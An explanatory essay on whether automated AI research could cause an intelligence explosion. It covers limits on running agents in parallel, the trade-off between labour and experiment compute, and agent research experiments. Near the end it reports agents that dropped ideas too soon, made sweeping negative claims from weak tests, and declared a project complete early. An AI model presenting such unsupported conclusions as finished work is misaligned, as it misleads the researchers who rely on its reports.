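Even with a low exponent λ, the formula allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough workers are added. At λ = 0.3, for example, ten billion times as many workers would make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell thinks it is implausible that adding workers could speed up progress without limit.

He asks readers to imagine a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, make the changes and test them, and they will probably need several rounds of this before the factory produces robots any faster. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without something like it, extra engineers can't remove the time successive rounds take.

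Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or agents divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and put the results together. Simulators are one example, and he also names Anthropic's agent teams. At any moment this technology sets a ceiling on how much research effort is useful:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, parallelization ceiling)

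Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 researchers and a company goes from 1,000 to 100,000. Its effective input rises tenfold, and the other 90,000 researchers add nothing. With λ at 0.5, progress speeds up by about 3.2 times, compared with 10 times under the standard formula, which has no ceiling. Better tools raise the ceiling later, so it is not a physical limit. Trammell believes that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than this ceiling did, which would explain why economists could leave the ceiling out. Automated research could change that by quickly making researchers plentiful.

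By his account, no model that economists and AI forecasters had used included such a ceiling. Adding one could change results as large as those in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere, and growth becomes explosive within six years.

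Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each holding a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a device that stored them all would be too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and sensible choices depend on earlier results.

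### Serial depth and coordination

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. The first is the serial depth of experiments, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that each depend on the previous step's result. Training is such a chain, because each update to a model starts from the weights the previous update produced. A company can run more experiments at once by buying more chips, but shortening any one chain requires faster chips or a different method.

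Depth limits how much extra workers can speed up research. In another example with invented numbers, a research programme consists of 1,000 one-day experiments in 50 rounds of 20, and researchers design each round using the results of the last. One worker needs 1,000 days and 20 workers need 50. A thousand workers also need 50 days, because at most 20 experiments are ever ready to run. In general, the time can't fall below the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round, and the most workers the programme can keep busy is the total work divided by the depth. If better theory let researchers skip half the rounds and run 40 experiments in each of the others, the programme could use 40 workers and finish in 25 days.

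*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) uses the same reasoning to ask when a crash programme to build human-level AI would make sense. Large budgets help most when there are several promising approaches to try at once, and much less when sub-problems have to be solved in sequence or each test is slow. In a robotics experiment in *ENPIRE* (2026), agents tried several approaches at once, each testing its own hypothesis on its own robot, and they copied or merged each other's successful methods. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the time to a reliable method, because the robots didn't have to wait for each other to finish their trials.

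The other reason for a ceiling is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell argues that only a finite number can coordinate productively at any given time, and that raising this number is a research problem with the same limits.

A company can also spread its agents over many projects. Under Gustafson's law in computing, extra processors can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one fixed problem sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts this with Amdahl's law. If one project can use 20 agents, 1,000 separate projects can use 20,000, so the limit for a whole AI company is probably far higher than for any one team. But the paper applies Gustafson's law to routine problems and not to new ones. A company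 also has to combine the results in one model, and an improvement to the training data may stop helping once another team changes the architecture.

### How fast the ceiling rises

Whether the ceiling prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how fast it moves. Suppose that each doubling of AI technology makes ideas harder to find, so that a steady pace needs twice as many usefully employed agents. Over the same doubling, the number of available agents rises eightfold, because algorithms improve and companies buy more chips. Trammell's three cases then look like this, with λ at 0.5 and agents already as numerous as the ceiling allows:

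- **The ceiling keeps up with the agents.** It rises at least eightfold, all the agents find useful work, and the pace of progress doubles with each doubling of technology. This is the explosion that standard models predict.
- **The ceiling rises faster than technology but more slowly than the number of agents.** If it rises fourfold, the pace goes up about 1.4 times with each doubling. Progress still explodes, but later.
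- **The ceiling rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.** Here it doubles, which just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Automation may have raised the rate of progress, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

The three cases change what forecasters can conclude from historical data. They often compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms improved more slowly than inputs grew, both Trammell's model and the standard one imply that research on a fixed stock of inputs won't lead to an explosion. If algorithms improved faster, the standard model implies an explosion, but in Trammell's the outcome still depends on the ceiling. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is right. He thinks automated research will in all probability cause a technological explosion, and says that the effect of the ceiling on its timing has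 "barely been studied".

There is some evidence that training can raise the limit on what agents gain from dividing work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as an organisation, in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists and all agents received the same reward for the group's result. After training, the eight-specialist organisation beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. Two other models that used the same organisational tools without this training each did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. One of them came from the same base model, so the training probably made much of the difference. During training, the organisations also appointed more team leaders, and the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work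 rose from 40% to 67%.

Changes that need fewer resources can help too. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to make low-level programs for graphics chips run faster. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents exploring independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience but had no roles. The two ranges imply that in at least one test, sharing without roles did worse than not sharing at all. *s³* (2026) instead gives agents no roles or leader, so identical copies have to learn through training how to divide a search and avoid repeating work. These results show that parallelization technology is improving, but none measures whether it improves as fast as the supply of agents grows, which is what separates the three cases.

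### What copies gain and lose

Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large, one-time increase in the ceiling on parallel work. A new copy of an agent can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, so it doesn't need years of education or weeks of introduction to a project. That removes one of the two causes of Brooks's law, the time it takes to train newcomers. Copies can also share code and complete experiment logs. In the system that Zarov and colleagues built, any agent can read the full record of a teammate's work, whereas a human manager has no such access to an employee's thoughts.

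A one-time rise in the ceiling can make room for years of growth in the number of agents. If it multiplied the ceiling by 100 and the number of agents doubled every six months, the agents would take more than three years to use up the extra room, even if coordination improved no further. Trammell's argument is strongest for the later part of an intelligence explosion, when the number of virtual researchers would be growing fastest. It is weaker as a prediction about the next year or two, unless AI companies are already near the ceiling.

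Agents that share weights also share blind spots. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Yang and colleagues similarly found that sixteen identical agents did worse than two different ones. The one-time gain is therefore uneven, because copies should be unusually good at carrying out an agreed plan and combining the pieces, but unusually bad at noticing that the plan is wrong. Trammell calls the lack of variety "a severe limitation" today but expects it to pass, since developers can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain. Fine-tuning, and models that keep learning from their own work, could eventually make teams of agents more varied than human teams.

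Automation can also speed up research without adding agents, and the ceiling on parallel work limits these gains much less. Agents may become more intelligent and think faster, and they won't leave to found a competitor. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary AI companies that have the same computing power but different numbers of researchers and different amounts of time. If a company with fewer researchers and much less time would make far less progress, then by the same reasoning a large automated workforce that thinks much faster should make far more. Faster thinking shortens every thinking step in a sequence, but not the wait for a training run.

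### Experiments with growing teams

Trammell proposes giving progressively larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. NanoGPT is a small language model that people compete publicly to train faster in the NanoGPT speedrun. The fixed period is important because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, and over a long project that can look just like a parallelization penalty. Researchers could find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

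Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a second approach that needs no agents. Researchers could check whether each past improvement to NanoGPT helps without the others. If so, people could have found them all at the same time. Improvements that help only in combination probably had to come one after another.

No published study appears to have run the full experiment. Two Prime Intellect studies of NanoGPT compare models rather than team sizes. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours over two weeks on some 10,000 training runs. The better one cut training steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. The follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 separate runs by 18 models. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in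 human labour. That figure combines the two effects that Trammell wants to separate, since people made their improvements one after another on a problem that was getting harder.

Small teams of agents have been tested on a similar problem, training a model called nanochat, with conflicting results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did no better than one on nanochat, although they raised the best score on a programming-contest problem by 21%. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that agents organised into teams for architecture, training schedule and optimiser did outperform a single agent. It measures progress per experiment instead of per hour, so it doesn't show how much time the teams saved. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* also found that agents slowed down as their sessions grew longer, even when they communicated, and that clearing their sessions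 restored progress on some tasks. In Trammell's experiment, a team may therefore level off because its members' sessions have grown too long rather than because it has too many members.

*Agensh* (2026) compared the widest range of agent counts, from 1 to 1,024, using the same model, harness and six-hour limit throughout. The agents had to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9%, and 1,024 reached 55.1%. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that, so returns were falling, but the score was still rising at 1,024. Copying existing software is much easier to divide than research, because the finished program already shows what every part should do.

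Other experiments show that communication affects where returns level off. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 agents working alone achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. A similar result would be expected if the agents' scores followed a bell curve. The best of 20 would then beat the average by about 1.9 standard deviations and the best of 100 by about 2.5, so 20 agents would get roughly three quarters of the gain. Agents in teams that communicated kept improving for longer. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than either 100 separate agents or one large team.

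*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula that predicts the performance of research agents from their number and the time they have, and the fit is close. But the formula assumes that performance approaches a perfect score as the number of agents grows without limit, however little time they have. Trammell disputes this assumption, so a close fit over the range tested isn't evidence against him.

Time saved is the measure closest to λ. Zarov and colleagues calculate that, with the same number of tokens, their organisations reached about the same scores as a single agent in roughly a third of the time. If all nine agents were working throughout, that corresponds to λ = 0.5, since 9^0.5 = 3. If fewer were active, λ would be higher. This is a single estimate from a small range of team sizes, on benchmark tasks that were mostly not research.

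OpenAI has used far more agents on a much harder problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Zarov and colleagues report that around 10,000 agents were running at once in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof. This suggests that some research can already be divided among a large number of agents, although nobody can tell how many of the 10,000 were needed without a smaller group for comparison. Mathematics is also a favourable case because agents can work on a proof without waiting for training runs.

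## Computing power for experiments

Testing an idea for improving a language model usually requires a training run. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model would learn faster if its training text were ordered from easy to difficult. No theory predicts how much such a change will help a model with billions of parameters that all adjust to one another, so the researcher trains one model with the change and one without, then compares their scores. Agents that write the code faster don't reduce the chips or time needed for the two runs.

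Experiment compute is the computing power used for tests like this one, not for running agents, serving customers or training the final model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, say that before a final training run begins, AI companies pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that they never release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

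### Why small experiments can mislead

Companies save compute by trying an idea on a small model first and moving to larger ones only if it helps. But the results can change with scale. In an invented example, a company's usual method might have an error score of C^−0.10, where C is compute relative to the smallest test. A new method might score 0.9 × C^−0.08. The new method's error score is 10% lower in the smallest test, but the scores are equal at about 200 times the compute, and the new method's is 8% higher at 10,000 times. This can happen if a change gives a small model something that a large one would learn from the data anyway, such as hints about grammar. Other changes make training slightly unstable, which does no harm in a short run but can ruin a long one.

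Some ideas fail when tested on small models but would work on larger ones. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one AI researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

Some evidence suggests that this pattern is general. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose figures appear in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied how fast better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining, the first stage of training. They found that it fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier, which compounds to about 8 and 98 over five years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain in efficiency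 may come from a handful of changes that help more as training compute grows. If so, a company that tested ideas only on small models would tend to undervalue the changes that matter most.

### The elasticity of substitution

Extra agents could partly make up for scarce experiment compute by designing experiments better or predicting more of the results in advance. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity formula:

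Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour and C is experiment compute, all measured as multiples of today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per worker.

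This example uses a = 0.5 and ten times the labour, with no extra compute. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the pace of research is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8 times today's. With unlimited labour, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and the pace reaches its ceiling of 1/0.5, or 2 times today's. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^a × C^(1−a). Ten times the labour then gives 10^0.5, or 3.2 times today's pace, and the pace has no ceiling as labour grows.

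| σ | ρ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The bottom row is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1, because each adds little without the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

A tenfold increase in labour has a similar effect whether σ is 0.8 or 1. The difference widens as labour grows, so people who disagree about σ can expect similar progress over the next year but very different progress in an intelligence explosion. L in the table is labour after any parallelization penalty, so a tenfold increase in L may require far more than ten times as many agents.

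### Agents and experiments on the same chips

The table holds experiment compute fixed, but agents run on chips too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents and similar uses had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That share can't have been above 1% at the start, so experiments may not have lost much, but the share can't grow 100-fold again.

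Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 chips for research. Agents do all the research labour and use 10,000 of the chips, and experiments use the other 90,000. With σ at 1 and a at 0.5, tripling the agents leaves 70,000 chips for experiments and makes research 1.5 times as fast. Research is fastest with five times as many agents, at about 1.7 times its original speed. With nine times as many agents, experiments have only 10,000 chips left and research goes no faster than at the start.

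If σ is 0.5, the company gains the most by running 2.5 times as many agents, which would make research 1.25 times as fast. Running nine times as many would slow research to about a fifth of its original pace.

More efficient models ease the shortage of computing power, because the same chips can then run more agents. Buying more chips also helps, although Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that the leading companies may not be able to keep expanding their computing power faster than world supply grows. Models of an intelligence explosion often omit the trade-off between using chips to run agents and using them for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for experiments and for training, but leaves the division of chips among these uses to future research.

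### Estimating σ from what companies buy

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. A tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would lead to about 380 times as much compute per employee if σ is 2.58, but only about three times as much if σ is 0.5.

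Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead assumed that research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest model, and that the number of such experiments matters rather than the raw amount of compute. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

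The reversal comes from how compute is priced. A unit of compute became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Spending a larger share on something suggests that it is a good replacement for labour if its price is falling, but that companies can't do without it if its price is rising.

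The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Both estimates of σ would be unaffected if the true ratio were different but constant, but they would be distorted if it changed over time.

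The problem is worse for the second version. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute. The assumption makes this number constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation Whitfill and Wu fitted, so the fit is nearly perfect partly because of the assumption. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

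The first version's result is also uncertain. With data from 2020 onwards only, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When the price of compute is calculated differently, σ is 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a high one, at nearly 300 times today's pace. A year later both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

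### Guesses that assume σ is 1

Many forecasters simply use the Cobb-Douglas form and guess the exponents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research does this in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*. From some guesses and poll questions, he concludes that researchers at AI companies would work about 2.5 times slower if they had a tenth of the compute and had adapted to having less. Since 10^0.4 is 2.5, his formula is

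pace of research = labour^0.6 × compute^0.4

A researcher at METR (2026) guessed that AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of R&D, because R&D also needs compute. This corresponds to a pace proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Redwood Research guessed that doubling the pace would take a fivefold speed-up of labour, which implies a labour exponent of 0.43. A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives exponents of about one third for labour and two thirds for compute. With ten times the labour and the same compute, these exponents imply that R&D would go between 2.2 and 4 times as fast.

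All of these figures describe small or moderate changes from where companies are now. They can't show whether the gains would eventually reach a ceiling, because the formula behind them doesn't allow for one.

Greenblatt's figures also show why the past is a poor guide to what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold on fixed hardware. He puts recent growth at a factor of 1.6 a year for labour and 4 a year for hardware. By his formula, labour growth multiplied research effort by 1.3 a year and hardware growth multiplied it by 1.7, so about two thirds of the growth in research effort came from hardware, even though labour has the larger exponent.

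At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress results from investment in compute. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so the paper's forecast is not evidence against one.

### Davidson's case that compute would bind late

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against a serious compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applies to AI research, and labour and compute are given equal weight, then even unlimited labour could raise the pace of progress to only five or six times today's without more compute.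 Davidson had heard that estimates for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling anywhere from roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these estimates from other industries. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in the data, but an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by thousands. Most studies also look only a year or so ahead. If a factory doubles its workforce but keeps the same machines, the workers get in each other's way at first, and later the factory reorganises to use them better. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, and Davidson thinks fast-thinking agents might reorganise research in days or weeks. Finally, the estimates cover larger workforces, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would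 be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

These are good reasons to be less sure of the manufacturing figure, but the first, that nobody has tested the elasticity over such a range, doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low for AI research. The claim about reorganising in days is also doubtful if agents need experiments to find out which new way of working is better.

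When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. The number of experiments can therefore grow during an intelligence explosion even while the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson adds that agents may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of a company's compute.

Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are the near-frontier ones, and these don't get cheaper relative to the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms stretch the compute for the final run just as much as the compute for experiments. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a company can run

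E = 100 × total compute / compute for the largest run

such experiments. A company with ten times the compute of its largest run can do 1,000 of them. If its total compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can still do 1,000.

Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed. In a comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of his essay, one reader pointed out that the number of such experiments need not have fallen at any single company. A company that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the full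 size. Davidson's historical argument therefore depends on companies' largest runs having grown faster than their total compute, which he thought was probable but was not confident of.

**Better-chosen experiments.** Agents with plenty of time could plan each test more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and catch mistakes before they waste a run. How much this would help depends on how well people already choose experiments (their research taste). One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that near-perfect choices would not be much better than those competent researchers make now, partly because noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from them.

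**Routes that need little compute.** Davidson also argues that it is enough for one path to better AI to avoid the compute bottleneck. For instance, agents could improve harnesses, which takes few training runs. But the gains from such a path may soon run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of maximum efficiency and so could become at most twice as efficient. Once those gains are used up, progress on that path stalls until something else improves, a pattern the paper calls a "growth spurt".

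One commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* went further than Davidson and challenged the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since 2012, and labour perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If σ were well below 1, labour should by now be the scarce input, extra compute should be almost useless, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but that share is growing. Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the formula but less so against the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because companies have to buy much more compute just to keep the number of those experiments fairly steady. The choice between these two versions also reversed Whitfill and Wu's estimate. Whether σ is above or below 1 seems to depend mainly on how large an experiment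 has to be before its result can be trusted.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so σ is between 0.83 and 1 and the ceiling is at least 32 times today's pace. At those values, compute would be "unlikely" to block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but might well block it later. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

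Davidson also says that the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000 times. But his formula shows a large difference earlier. Across that range of ρ, ten times the labour gives 2.8 to 3.2 times the pace, while a thousand times the labour gives 10 to 32 times. So even on Davidson's own numbers, a compute bottleneck could remove about two thirds of the speed-up well before labour has grown 100,000 times.

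### What researchers expected from abundant labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers who were current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each imagined their company replacing every employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times faster, which would multiply research labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. The copies would run on separate chips, so the scenario excludes competition between agents and experiments for compute.

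The researchers estimated how much sooner a large project they had worked on would have finished, and then how long several years of ordinary AI progress would take. The overall speed-ups in the table follow from those answers.

| Researcher | Speed-up of own project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Effect of smaller experiments on experiment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% faster |
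| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | More than fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% faster |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said the company's experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously. Another listed many possible improvements to architecture, data and training settings, but testing each one would still require compute. The need for data from the physical world also came up, particularly in robotics.

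Some researchers expected more AI agents to speed up small experiments the most, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. They expected smaller gains for large experiments, since teams have usually already found the bugs at a smaller scale. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, takes little compute, and one researcher thought a shortage of skilled people limits it more than a shortage of chips.

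With a at 0.5, 900 times the labour would speed up research 30 times if σ were 1. The lowest answer, a speed-up of 2 times, corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, and the highest, 20 times, to about 0.93. Every answer therefore implies that labour and compute are complements (σ below 1), though losses from coordinating so many copies may explain part of the shortfall from 30 times. The answers are weak evidence, because they come from five people whom Forethought found through its own contacts, and who were guessing before anyone had worked alongside capable research agents. It's still informative that people with the same kind of job, given the same scenario, disagreed by a factor of ten.

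### Measuring the bottleneck directly

METR found no major bottleneck in sight at Anthropic in compute, algorithms or data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that this finding applies only to the next 12 months. METR also said that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident in the conclusion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that a company could measure σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with agents. The cheapest option in the paper is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

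Doubling the labour is probably too small a change for this purpose. If a is 0.5, twice the labour on the same compute makes research 1.41 times as fast when σ is 1 and 1.33 times as fast when σ is 0.5, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With ten times the labour, research is 3.2 times as fast when σ is 1 and 1.8 times as fast when σ is 0.5, a difference that a trial might be able to detect.

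## Research taste, or choosing what to try

A company that can't run more experiments can still learn more by running better ones. That depends on research taste, the skill of choosing what to try and when to drop it. *You can't skip exploration* breaks research output down into the number of experiments, how much people learn from each one, and how informative the chosen experiments are. Taste works mainly through the choice of experiments, and a simple formula shows its value:

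useful results = experiments run × share of experiments that give a useful result

Suppose a company has the chips for 100 experiments a month and 2% of them lead to an improvement, so it gets two. If better choices raise the success rate to 4%, it gets four, as many as it would get by doubling its chips. If it instead triples the number of agents proposing ideas, and the new ideas are no better, it still runs 100 experiments and gets two improvements, and the extra ideas go untested.

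Stopping failing experiments early also helps. If researchers could recognise and stop half of the failures halfway through, without stopping any successes, the same chips would be enough for about 132 experiments and yield 2.6 improvements.

Even experts find that most of their ideas fail. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

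### Two unpublished papers

Most benchmarks for research agents supply both the goal and a way to score it, which leaves little room for taste. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

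Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper is about detecting when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone has labelled that data. Accuracy can fall, for instance, when a hospital's patients change.

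Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit for its own model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and web access. It could start subagents and send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and an AI reviewer that filled in a NeurIPS review form.

The authors rejected both results, scoring the Personas paper 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments without help, so engineering problems don't explain the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

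Both graders also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them too soon. In the Personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the TabPFN run, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal was possible.

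The tests behind these decisions were weak because the agents used small sets of hand-picked examples or data changes they had made up. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, agents relying on it will discard seven in ten good ideas. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, so they discarded those first.

The AI reviewer found many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although each could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 budget, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours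 before the deadline.

To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the first run's problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, using a mode that coordinates several agents. The agents spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. They used most of the money to try one hypothesis after another, leaving little for testing the chosen solution at a larger scale. They found the kind of real data the first run had lacked, but again made no new contribution. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) reported impatience and poor use of resources in older models such as GPT-5, so these habits have lasted through more than one generation of models.

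Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were neither blind nor disinterested, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A bug in OpenClaw forced 19 resets across the two runs, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Because the task required a paper, an agent couldn't simply report that it had failed, which may have encouraged the negative-results papers. Even so, scores of 1 and 2 are low enough that a friendlier grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

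It is less clear how much AI progress depends on work of this kind. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team accept that agents can speed up narrow work with a measurable goal, such as making models more efficient. They don't expect this to produce explosive progress, but their experiment didn't test this prediction.

### Rediscovering a training method

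Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares agents' results with those of a published technique, so it does not depend on a grader's opinion in the same way. In the first round, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a model after its first stage of training, that would beat a strong existing method. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

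By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

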